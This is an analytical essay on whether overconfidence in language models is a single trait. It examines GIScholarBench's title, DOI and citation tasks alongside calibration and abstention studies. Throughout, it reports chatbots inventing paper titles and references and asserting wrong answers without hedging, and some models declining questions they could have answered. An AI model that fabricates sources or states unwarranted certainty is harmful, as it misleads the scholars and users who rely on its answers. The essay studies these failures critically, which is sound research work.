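# Whether overconfidence in language models is one trait or several task-specific failures

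## What it would mean for overconfidence to be one trait

A large language model learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write new text in reply to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their replies tend to be fluent and well organised whether or not they are right, so a wrong answer often looks just like a correct one. Researchers call a model overconfident when its answers express more certainty than its accuracy warrants. Overconfidence harms people who rely on those answers, such as a scholar who copies a false reference into a manuscript.

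*GIScholarBench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on three scholarly tasks: retrieving the titles and identifiers of papers, listing related papers, and proposing research directions. The paper reports overconfidence on all three tasks and calls it "task-invariant but form-varying". On that view, a wrong title, an unreliable citation list and a narrow set of research ideas are the same failing in different forms.

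If overconfidence is one trait, a developer can measure it on whichever task is easiest to grade and expect the result, and perhaps the remedy, to apply to other tasks. If it is a collection of separate failures, a good result on trivia questions doesn't predict whether a model will be overconfident when it lists citations, and each task needs its own test and remedy. But both "one trait" and "overconfidence" can mean several things.

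### Two senses of overconfidence

Li and colleagues call a model overconfident when it gives complete, assertive output that is wrong or unsupported. This is a behavioural sense of the word, judged from the model's wording and errors without asking how sure it is. A false title given without a hedge counts, for example. They stretch the idea further for research directions, where the individual suggestions are not false but the model offers the list with no warning about what it leaves out. Calling this overconfidence rests on a judgement about what an unhedged list implies to a reader.

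Behavioural overconfidence can still be quantified. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports an "overconfidence rate", the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. The rate was about 15% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 39% for a larger version of Meta's Llama and 49% for a smaller one. It reflects both wording and knowledge, since a model that words every answer strongly has an overconfidence rate equal to its error rate.

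The other sense comes from the study of calibration, which means agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Overconfidence in this sense is average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. A negative value is underconfidence.

Finding overconfidence in one sense does not establish it in the other. Suppose a chatbot supplies a definite title for each of 100 papers and gets 60 right. Its 40 assertive errors are overconfident behaviour. But if it reports 60% confidence in every title when asked, it is not overconfident in the calibration sense. If it reported 50%, it would be underconfident, despite making the same 40 errors. A model can also sound modest and still be overconfident in the calibration sense. If it says "I am about 70% sure, please check this" and such replies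 are right only 40% of the time, it is overconfident by 30 points.

Real data contain cases of the first kind. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, put several sets of questions to eleven models and asked for a probability with each answer. On multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's GPT-o3 was right 98% of the time but stated 83% confidence on average, so it was underconfident by about 15 points. It still sometimes chose a wrong option, and a user who saw only the chosen options would have had no warning. The same study shows how a calibration experiment can discard behavioural evidence. In 54 cases a model hedged with a phrase such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Michael and colleagues left those replies out because they had no rule for scoring them, whereas a behavioural study would have counted them in the model's favour.

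Li and colleagues did not ask the chatbots for confidence figures, do not claim to have measured calibration error, and leave that measurement to later research. Their claim of task-invariance is therefore about behaviour. Most experiments that cover enough models and tasks to test it measure calibration instead, so they test a related but different claim.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

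A calibration study needs a measure of confidence for every answer, and researchers obtain it in two main ways. Verbalised confidence is a level that the model states in words or numbers, such as "fairly sure" or "90%". Language models also write in small units of text called tokens and assign a probability to each possible next token. Token confidence comes from these probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, for example, researchers can read off the probability of the letter C relative to A, B and D. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call the two approaches explicit and implicit.

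Longer answers need a rule for combining the probabilities of several tokens. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is the square root of that, 0.6.

The choice of measure can even determine whether a model appears underconfident or overconfident. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question sets, giving 20 settings. They kept each answer and its grade fixed and varied only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. After a bare question, average token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings, which is underconfidence. After the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability, it was above accuracy in all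 20, which is overconfidence. Comparisons of overconfidence between tasks therefore have to hold the measure constant. Otherwise, a difference between measures will look like a difference between tasks.

### Three measures, and ten answers

Michael and colleagues define signed overconfidence over a set of questions Q as

overconfidence(Q) = conf(Q) − acc(Q)

where conf(Q) is the average confidence in the chosen answers and acc(Q) is the share of them that are correct. Across all their question sets the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, which gives +9 points.

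Signed overconfidence lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this. The researcher sorts the answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE(Q) = Σ (nₘ / |Q|) × |acc(Qₘ) − conf(Qₘ)|, summed over the bins m = 1 to M

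Here Qₘ is the set of answers in bin m, nₘ is the number of answers in that bin, and |Q| is the total number of answers. ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the signed gap computed from the same answers, and the two are equal when no two bins err in opposite directions. ECE alone does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

Discrimination is a different property, namely how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). Steyvers and Peters describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, chance level is 0.5, and perfect separation is 1. Only the order of the confidence values matters, so adding ten points to all of them doesn't change AUC.

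To illustrate the three measures, suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. It states 90% confidence in five answers, three of which are correct, and 30% confidence in the other five, two of which are correct.

- Average confidence is 60% and accuracy is 50%, so signed overconfidence is +10 points.
- At 90% confidence the accuracy is 60%, a gap of 30 points. At 30% confidence the accuracy is 40%, a gap of 10 points the other way. Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20.
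- Five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 4. AUC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60.

The next table keeps the accuracy at five out of ten and changes only the confidence.

| Invented confidence values | Signed overconfidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers (three right), 30% on five (two right) | +10 points | 0.20 | 0.60 |
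| The same answers at 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 50% on all ten answers | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95% on the five right answers, 85% on the five wrong ones | +40 points | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Lowering every figure by ten points removes the signed overconfidence but improves nothing else. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that a model can have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse. The last two rows are extreme cases of this. A model that gives 50% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated here but doesn't help its user spot errors. The model in the last row is highly overconfident, but a user who distrusted any answer below 90% would catch every mistake.

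*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) uses "calibration" for what most other papers call discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A finding of poor calibration in that paper therefore doesn't establish how far the model's average confidence is from its accuracy.

AUC also helps relate the two senses of overconfidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose either to pass it on to a fictitious user or to abstain by replying "I don't know". Kumaran then computed two AUC values from the same ratings, one for predicting the choice to abstain and one for predicting whether the answer was right. With ratings on a worded scale, the AUC for abstention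 was 0.05 to 0.26 higher than the AUC for correctness in all eight combinations of model and question set, so stated confidence was a better guide to whether a model would stand by its answer than to whether the answer was right. Assertive behaviour and high stated confidence may well go together, but a study has to measure separately how far each departs from accuracy.

### Four readings of "one trait"

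The statement that overconfidence is one trait across tasks could mean any of the following.

1. Models are overconfident on average in every task.
2. The models that are most overconfident in one task are also the most overconfident in others.
3. One cause, or one internal signal, produces the overconfidence in all tasks.
4. A correction learned in one task works in others.

"Task-invariant" fits reading 1 most closely. "Form-varying" hints at reading 3, because it suggests a single underlying thing that takes several forms. The evidence in *GIScholarBench* bears only on the behavioural version of reading 1. The study covered three chatbots, too few to establish a stable ranking, and it neither manipulated a possible cause nor trained a model.

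A positive signed gap on every task in a wide range, including easy ones, would support reading 1. A positive average over all tasks is not enough, since a few hard tasks can produce it. If models are reliably underconfident on even one kind of task, the reading is false as a universal claim, and Michael and colleagues report such underconfidence on easy tests. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because a model that is right 98% of the time can be overconfident by at most two points but underconfident by up to 98. The reading may also be true of some models and not others. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of how models assess their own performance, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note that smaller models are generally overconfident whatever the task, and larger ones mainly when the task is difficult.

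Reading 2 is about differences between models, and is similar to the question in psychology of whether some people are generally more overconfident than others. To test it, researchers measure signed overconfidence for many models on at least two tasks and check whether the models rank similarly on each. A clearly positive correlation between tasks supports the reading, and one near zero or below counts against it.

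Data from a single task cannot show whether overconfidence is one trait, because there is no second ranking of models to compare with the first. In Lee (2026), *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models matched three handwritten exam answers to the ages and genders of their writers. Lee treats stated confidence as a trait of the model, but the study has only this one task. Confidence minus accuracy ran from −27 points for Claude Fable 5 to +65 for DeepSeek V4. Most of that spread came from differences in accuracy, which ranged from 23% to 94%, while average confidence ranged only from 64% to 88%. This is a general problem for reading 2. If all models state similar confidence, the weakest will be the most overconfident, and a model that is weak at everything will look overconfident by disposition. A convincing test has to show that the ranking holds among models of similar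 accuracy. It also has to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy, not confidence alone. Moran and Whiting found that models which often say yes when asked whether they can answer a question tend to do so on other benchmarks too, with a typical correlation of about 0.5, but a model can be highly confident everywhere and overconfident only where it fails.

To show a common cause (reading 3), researchers have to change the suspected cause and check that overconfidence falls in several dissimilar tasks. If it falls in one task but not in another, overconfidence in the second has some other source. Two papers suggest candidate causes. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated confidence in two small models to internal components that were largely the same for three sets of factual questions, and adjusting those components improved calibration. *Large Language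 Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as theirs rather than the user's, in mathematics as well as in factual questions. Both findings concern stated confidence in the answer to a question. Neither experiment tested whether the same causes also lead models to list doubtful citations without hedging.

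Reading 4 can be tested by training a model on one task and measuring its overconfidence on a second, untrained task before and after, to see whether the effect transfers. The choice of second task matters, because a new subject is a smaller step than a new kind of judgement. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found some transfer to new subjects but no reliable transfer to new kinds of judgement. Failure to transfer does not rule out a common cause, since training may change only how a model fills in one format of answer.

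### How the readings come apart

A study can confirm one of the four readings and refute another with the same numbers. The following invented figures give the signed overconfidence of three models on two tasks, in percentage points.

| Invented model | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | +30 | +5 |
| B | +20 | +15 |
| C | +10 | +25 |

Every value is positive, so the models are overconfident in both tasks and reading 1 holds. But each ten-point drop in overconfidence on task 1 goes with a ten-point rise on task 2. The correlation across models is therefore −1, the lowest possible, and reading 2 fails as badly as it can. Someone who picked model C because it was the least overconfident on task 1 would have picked the most overconfident model for task 2.

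Reading 2 can also hold when reading 1 fails. If the task 1 values stay the same and the task 2 values are −5, −15 and −25 for models A, B and C, then A has the highest value on both tasks and C the lowest. The correlation is therefore +1, and reading 2 holds. Reading 1 fails because all three models are underconfident on task 2.

A common cause could still produce the reversed ranking in the table. Suppose all three models habitually state 90% confidence on every question, and their accuracy is 60%, 70% and 80% on task 1 and 85%, 75% and 65% on task 2. Their overconfidence would then match the table. That one habit accounts for all the overconfidence in both tasks, as reading 3 requires, and the ranking reverses only because the models' accuracy ranking does.

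Even if overconfidence has a common cause, a fix that works on one task may not work on another. Suppose a developer trains model A on task 1 until it states 60% confidence there, which matches its accuracy, and the model then also states 60% on task 2, where it is right 85% of the time. Its overconfidence on task 2 moves from +5 points to −25, and its ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The training has lowered confidence on both tasks but made calibration worse on task 2. A transfer experiment therefore has to report accuracy and the sign of the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy on the new task, along with any fall in stated confidence.

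## Retrieving the titles and identifiers of papers

The first task in *GIScholarBench* gives a chatbot a paper's DOI, the permanent identifier that a publisher registers for each article, and asks for the title, or gives the title and asks for the DOI. Each question has one right answer, so overconfident behaviour should be easier to establish here than in the other two tasks, because a grader needs only to count the unhedged wrong answers. But the benchmark reports accuracy rather than that count.

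### Corpus, chatbots and collection

Li and colleagues took their papers from Scopus, a bibliographic database. They collected articles from January 2020 to December 2025 in 25 journals on geographic information science, the study of how to represent and analyse data about places. After they removed duplicates and records without a DOI or an abstract, 10,865 papers remained. They used the titles and DOIs in the Scopus records as the correct answers, so nobody had to label anything by hand.

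The researchers put their questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.3 through the public websites. A browser extension entered one prompt at a time, waited for the reply and saved the text, pausing occasionally to stay within the sites' usage limits. Four versions of the task for three chatbots come to about 130,000 requests. This method captures what users see, but it makes the experiment hard to repeat because the companies keep changing these products, sometimes without announcing it.

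Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 date from autumn 2025, and ChatGPT 5.3 from the first half of 2026. All three companies now have newer models. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, covered GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) on November 17, and Gemini 4 Neon in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) a day later.

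### Prompts, scoring and results

The chatbot had to find a paper's DOI in one task and its title in the other, and each task had a Strong and a Weak prompt. For DOIs, the Strong prompt gave the paper's title, abstract and keywords, while the Weak prompt gave only the title and the word "GIScience". For titles, the Strong prompt gave the DOI, abstract and keywords and included an instruction to check that the answer was consistent with the abstract. The Weak prompt just asked for the title, without that instruction.

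A DOI answer counts as correct if the true DOI appears anywhere in the reply, so a chatbot that offers several candidates gets full credit when one of them is right. A title counts as correct if it matches the true title exactly, if either title contains the other, or if

|K(generated) ∩ K(true)| / |K(true)| ≥ 0.6

where K is the set of content words in a title, without words such as "the" and "of". At least 60% of the true title's content words must therefore appear in the generated one. Take an invented paper called "Mapping urban heat exposure with mobile phone data in Vienna", which has eight content words. The answer "Urban heat exposure and mobile phone use in Madrid" shares five of them, or 63%, and would pass, although it names a different study.

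ChatGPT was the most accurate chatbot overall. It found the right DOI for 87% of papers with the Strong prompt and 61% with the Weak one, and the extra context also helped Claude and Gemini find DOIs. For titles, only Gemini was more accurate with the prompt that asked for verification than with the Weak prompt. Claude's accuracy fell from 48% to 28%, and ChatGPT's from 83% to 81%.

### Why Claude's accuracy fell

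Li and colleagues think that the chatbots made up a plausible title to fit the abstract instead of reporting that they couldn't find the real one. Their hypotheses had included the possibility that a model told to verify its answer might rewrite it for surface consistency. This makes sense, because an invented title that summarises the abstract well will pass a check against the abstract even if it doesn't match the DOI.

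The accuracy figures alone only weakly support this explanation. If the instruction makes models more likely to invent titles, accuracy should have fallen for all three, but only Claude's fell much. The scoring rule also weakens the explanation, because a title built from the words of the abstract will often share most of its content words with the real title and so count as correct. A direct test would measure how closely the wrong titles resemble the abstract under each prompt. Li and colleagues describe titles built from the abstract but do not report that comparison.

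Missing replies could also have lowered the score. Li and colleagues divide the number of correct answers by 10,865 even if the browser failed to collect some replies, so a missing reply lowers the score as much as a false title does. Claude's drop is equivalent to about 2,170 fewer correct answers. If Claude had been right 48% of the time under both prompts, losing 42% of its replies to the Strong prompt would have produced the same score of 0.28. Li and colleagues would probably have commented on a loss that large, but they don't report how many replies they collected for each prompt, and smaller losses could explain part of the drop.

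The scoring also has no category for abstention. A chatbot that replies "I could not find a paper with this DOI" gets the same zero as one that invents a title. Li and colleagues write that none of the models "meaningfully signal uncertainty or abstain" when retrieval fails, but they publish no count of declined or hedged replies and no rule for recognising them. This leaves open a third explanation for Claude's result, that its accuracy fell because it became more cautious and declined to give titles it could not verify.

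Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, saw this happen in a much older model. They asked for an answer and whether the model was certain of it, then counted how many right and wrong answers were marked certain or uncertain. They then warned Meta's Llama 2 that it would be punished for calling a wrong answer certain. On a set of questions drawn from Google searches, the share that it answered wrongly but with certainty fell from 55% to 18%. Its accuracy also fell, from 30% to 23%, so the warning would have looked harmful if they had measured only accuracy.

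Two models with the same accuracy can also behave very differently. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about particular entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of them correctly. Llama gave false descriptions in 30% of cases and Gemma in 59%, because Llama declined far more often. Claude Sonnet 4, the predecessor of the Claude model in *GIScholarBench*, declined 49% of the *KGHaluBench* questions, so the later model may also have abstained often. However, Li and colleagues saw the replies, and their remark that the chatbots did not meaningfully abstain counts against this explanation. A count of abstentions would have settled the question, but they did not publish one.

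### What the chatbots could look up

Li and colleagues chose the public websites partly to capture features such as retrieval augmentation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers, but they do not report whether web search was on for any of the three chatbots.

ChatGPT's results suggest that it was looking papers up. Giving it the abstract and keywords raised its accuracy by 26 points, even though many DOIs end in arbitrary digits that can't be deduced from an abstract. The extra words would help a search engine find the right record, but they might also help a model recall a paper from its training data, so the inference isn't certain.

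How to interpret a wrong answer depends on whether the chatbot could search. A chatbot without search must rely on memory. The corpus runs to December 2025, after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the newest papers could not have been in that model's training data, and without search it should have abstained on them. A chatbot that searched and still gave a false title either misread what it found or failed to report that it had found nothing. If only some of the chatbots searched, the differences in accuracy between them may reflect their tools more than their readiness to guess.

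### Whether current models abstain

Most current models still guess on many questions that they cannot answer, though a few now rarely do. The broadest comparison uses *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer them from memory. A wrong answer lowers a model's score and declining costs nothing. The benchmark's hallucination rate is

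wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + declined questions)

which is the share of questions without a correct answer on which the model gave a wrong one.

When the first version came out, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro, from the same generation as the Gemini in *GIScholarBench*, led with a score of 13 on a scale from −100 to 100. Scores have risen a great deal since then, even though Artificial Analysis later removed the easiest questions. The next table combines results from the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) with the current standings in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Values the company doesn't give are calculated from its other figures, and rounding affects some totals.

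| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly and gives fewer false answers in total than Claude Opus 5.5. But when it doesn't have the correct answer, it guesses more than half the time. Gemini 4 Argon answers far fewer questions correctly but almost never guesses wrongly. The rate of wrong guesses also depends on a model's settings, since Gemini 4 Carbon's is only 4% at medium reasoning effort.

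Newer models do not always abstain more often. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50%, and Artificial Analysis measured 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rate rose from Argon to Carbon. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

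Developers can train models to abstain. The technical report *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of Arabic and English models that usually decline when they cannot answer a factual question correctly. With high-effort reasoning, they do so at every size and in both languages. In the same comparison, two of the three leading commercial models guessed on almost every such question.

### When models can search

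All these factual tests rely on memory. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) studied six models that could search a closed folder of financial documents, which is closer to what a chatbot with web search does. Each model had to give an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100, so it could not abstain. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones.

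The extra documents lowered accuracy for all six models, but they affected the models' willingness to answer differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro freely gave a wrong answer on 33% of the questions, up from 15%. For Claude Fable 5 this share fell from 11% to 6%, because on 55% of the questions it kept searching until its budget ran out and answered only when it had to. Those forced answers were right 72% of the time, compared with 87% for the answers it gave freely, so its reluctance to answer was some indication of its accuracy. Stated confidence was less useful, since Sánchez found that the models reported the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The test has only 41 questions, each run three times, and some of the study's conclusions depend on how the grader judged the answers.

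Sánchez also gave the models a quiz on reading charts, and some were overconfident while others were underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 98% confidence on average and was right 84% of the time. Claude Fable 5 stated 89% and was right 97% of the time.

### Abstaining on the right questions

A high abstention rate does not prove that a model abstains on the right questions. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from the findings of Arctic research papers, with "I abstain from answering" among the options. They then made a second version of each question by replacing the correct option with a false one, and ran eight recent models three times on each version.

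When the correct option was present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, so rates varied widely even among models from one company. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 percentage points each. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra and Sol each chose an incorrect option at least 89% of the time when no correct one was available.

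The small average change is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. A model without knowledge of a paper's findings has no way to detect that the right option is missing, so abstaining is reasonable in both versions. Wilcox and colleagues count abstention as an error whenever the right option is present, even if the model's answer would have been a guess. But a lack of knowledge does not explain why Terra and Sol almost never abstain.

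The wording of a question also affects how often models give false answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six smaller open models about concepts that do not exist. The models gave false answers 33% of the time when asked what a concept means, and 16% of the time when asked whether it exists. Asking for the title that belongs to a DOI resembles asking what a concept means, because it assumes that the title exists.

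*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested whether models give fewer false answers when the prompt explicitly lets them decline. It removed two of the five answers shared by each group of reading-comprehension questions, so that some questions had no right answer left. Models gave false answers to between 17% and 100% of these questions. When the prompt listed "none" as an option, the range dropped to between 10% and 56%, but ten of the eleven models also declined more questions that they could have answered. Li and colleagues propose testing an explicit "Not Found" instruction in future work, and this result suggests that it would lead models to invent fewer titles but also to give fewer correct ones.

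In the same study, the strongest model gave false answers to 17% of the unanswerable reading questions, 38% of those in graduate-level science and 54% of those in medicine with images. It guessed in every subject, which fits the claim that overconfident behaviour appears in every task. But its rate of false answers was more than three times as high for medicine as for reading, so a developer who had tested it only on reading comprehension would have badly underestimated how often it guesses about medicine.

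## Listing related papers and citations

The second task in *GIScholarBench* asks for a list of papers instead of a single title or DOI. A chatbot can be overconfident here in another way, by listing more papers than it can reliably recall. Li and colleagues conclude that all three chatbots did this. The scores don't establish that, and ChatGPT may even have scored low because it stopped too early.

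### Task and scoring

For each of 816 seed papers, the researchers asked a chatbot to name up to 20 real papers that the seed paper cites or that cite it. The correct answers were all such papers in the benchmark's own corpus. Each seed paper had between 1 and 352 of them, with an average of 47.3. The Full prompt gave the seed paper's title, abstract and keywords, and the Short prompt gave only its title.

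Chatbots don't always reproduce a title word for word, so Li and colleagues matched titles by similarity. They turned each title into a list of numbers representing its words and its sequences of three to five characters, with more weight on the rarer ones. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 for identical titles and 0 for titles with no words or sequences in common. A listed title counted as a hit if its similarity to a correct title was above 0.20, and each correct title could count only once.

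If Mᵢ is the number of hits for seed paper i and nᵢ is the number of papers the chatbot listed, the four measures are:

- Avg Hits, the average of Mᵢ over all seed papers
- P@20, or precision, the average of Mᵢ / min(nᵢ, 20), which is roughly the share of listed papers that are hits
- Hit@1, the share of seed papers with Mᵢ ≥ 1
- Hit@10, the share of seed papers with Mᵢ ≥ 10

Hit@1 here means at least one hit anywhere in the list, so none of the four measures depends on the order of the entries. In search engine research, Hit@1 usually means that the first result is right.

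Claude found the most papers, with an average of 10.3 hits and a precision (P@20) of 0.53. Its Hit@1 was above 0.96 and its Hit@10 above 0.60 with both prompts. ChatGPT had almost the same precision, about 0.52, but its Hit@10 was 0.08 with the Full prompt and 0.14 with the Short one. Gemini's precision was 0.23 with the Full prompt and 0.17 with the Short one. Across all chatbots and prompts, Hit@1 ranged from 0.70 to 0.97, Hit@10 ranged from 0.08 to 0.61, and P@20 never exceeded 0.55.

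### Whether the lists run on too long

Li and colleagues infer from the gap between Hit@1 and Hit@10 that the chatbots keep producing plausible references "even after reliable retrieval capacity has been exhausted". But the gap would appear even if the last entry in every list were as reliable as the first, because ten hits are harder to get than one. Suppose a chatbot always lists 20 papers and each has an independent 50% chance of being a hit. Its Hit@1 would be almost exactly 1 and its Hit@10 would be 0.59, which is close to Claude's result. If the chance were 25%, Hit@1 would still be above 0.99 but Hit@10 would fall to 0.01.

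Under this simple model, with a 23% chance of a hit for each entry, Gemini would reach ten hits for fewer than 1% of seed papers, but with the Full prompt it did so for 20%. Its hits must therefore cluster on certain seed papers. It may have learned some parts of the literature much better than others, or it may have scored well on seed papers with hundreds of correct answers.

ChatGPT's Hit@10 was low for a different reason, which is that its lists were often too short. Li and colleagues note that it tended to give fewer than 20 papers. At a precision of 0.52, a list needs about 19 papers to contain ten hits on average. If ChatGPT had stopped after 14 papers each time, it would have reached ten hits for about 12% of seed papers, which is within the range they observed. Stopping early therefore lowers Hit@10, even though it is the opposite of running on.

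The prompt also gave the chatbots conflicting instructions, to list "at least 20" likely references and to leave out any work they were uncertain was real. A chatbot that is confident in only 14 papers can't do both. ChatGPT's shorter lists may mean that it prioritized leaving out doubtful works, as a cautious model should.

When a prompt asks for a fixed number of references, models nearly always supply them. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, with no commentary. The models produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested, and only one model refused a topic. A full list is therefore partly a result of following the request. Because commentary was banned, the models also couldn't mark a reference as doubtful.

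*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models keep listing references after they run out of ones they know, by measuring accuracy at each position in the list. Nine open models listed 5, 10 or 15 references from memory on 50 topics in computer science. The first two references in a list were the most accurate. Errors rose sharply at the third and then stayed level. Longer lists were less accurate for every model. When the request went from 5 references to 15, the share of correct titles fell from 53% to 34% for Mistral Small and from 46% to 40% for Qwen2.5-32B.

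This supports Li and colleagues' general idea, since the models kept listing references after their most reliable ones. But accuracy dropped after the first two entries and did not keep falling. These models are also fairly small and worked without search, so the three chatbots may behave differently. Li and colleagues could check this by scoring the entries in their own lists by position.

### Why a miss may be a real paper

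A miss in *GIScholarBench* may be a real reference. The corpus contains nothing published before 2020, but models are prompted for "foundational / landmark studies" as well as recent work. A landmark paper from 1995 would therefore count as a miss even if the seed paper cites it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the limited corpus makes the scores conservative, but they still describe the unmatched references as unverifiable.

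This limit probably excludes many of the papers that models cite most reliably. *GhostCite* (2026), a large study of citations written by language models, reports that the share of invented citations rose with the publication year given, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. All the papers in the corpus are from the later part of that period.

Two other features lower the scores. Claude is asked only for papers that the seed paper would cite, but the correct answers also include later papers that cite it. A seed paper with fewer than ten correct answers also can never count towards Hit@10. At most about 39% of seed papers can have so few, since Claude reached ten hits for about 61%.

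The similarity threshold has the opposite effect, because it can count wrong titles as hits. For example, the invented title used earlier, "Mapping urban heat exposure with mobile phone data in Vienna", shares the words "urban" and "data" with another invented title, "Estimating urban flood risk from satellite radar data in Jakarta". Each has eight content words, so if all words had equal weight and character sequences played no part, their similarity would be 2/8, or 0.25, which is above the threshold. The actual method gives less weight to common words, so this pair might not pass, but many papers in the same field have similar titles. Li and colleagues don't report checking a sample of matches by hand, so the size of this error is unknown.

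### Invented references

An unmatched entry may be an invented paper or a real one with no link to the seed paper. A source cited for a particular sentence can also be real and relevant but fail to support the sentence's claim.

Inventing a paper is clearly overconfident, as is inventing a title for a DOI. Listing a real but irrelevant paper is weaker evidence of overconfidence. Li and colleagues asked for "likely" references, so a model that listed a real paper the seed paper doesn't cite was asked to guess and guessed wrong. Overstating what a source shows is also overconfident, because the model claims more than its evidence supports.

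Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, measured how often models invent references. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. They then searched four bibliographic databases for every title the models gave. Their matching rule was much stricter than the one in *GIScholarBench*, which uses a different similarity scale. A title needed a similarity of at least 0.90, and a person reviewed every candidate match.

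Of 24,518 responses, 55% named a paper that the researchers could not find. This share ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Across all models, 31% of responses named a real paper with an identifier that led to it, and 12% named a real paper without one. The models declined in 1.7% of cases.

The study includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model tested in *GIScholarBench*. Claude invented 13% of its references, and 77% were real papers with a working identifier. The tasks differ, and supplying one reference is easier than supplying 20. Still, this result suggests that many of the 47% of Claude's entries counted as misses in *GIScholarBench* were real papers.

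Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references largely because it declined 52% of the requests. Of the references it did give, 21% were invented, a higher share than for Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. Declining was often reasonable, though, because in 50 of the 69 passages the original reference was itself fabricated.

Even references to real papers often contained false details. Among those with a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time but the list of authors only 52%. The models typically gave the correct first author and invented the others. Topaz and colleagues accepted lists shortened with "et al.", so the models could have avoided these errors by ending the list after the correct names. This resembles the running on that Li and colleagues describe, but within a single reference. However, the prompt asked for complete references, which may have led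 the models to fill in names.

Web search reduces the number of sources that language models invent but doesn't always eliminate them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten systems gave as sources. It counted a link as invented if it did not work and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no saved copy. Between 3% and 13% of links were invented by this definition, though some may have led to real pages that the archive never saved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate in deep research mode, in which a system searches repeatedly and writes a long report. It gave 113 links per question. OpenAI's deep research system gave 41, also far more than ordinary chatbots with search, but only 3.5% were invented, so a long list of sources doesn't have to contain many false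 ones.

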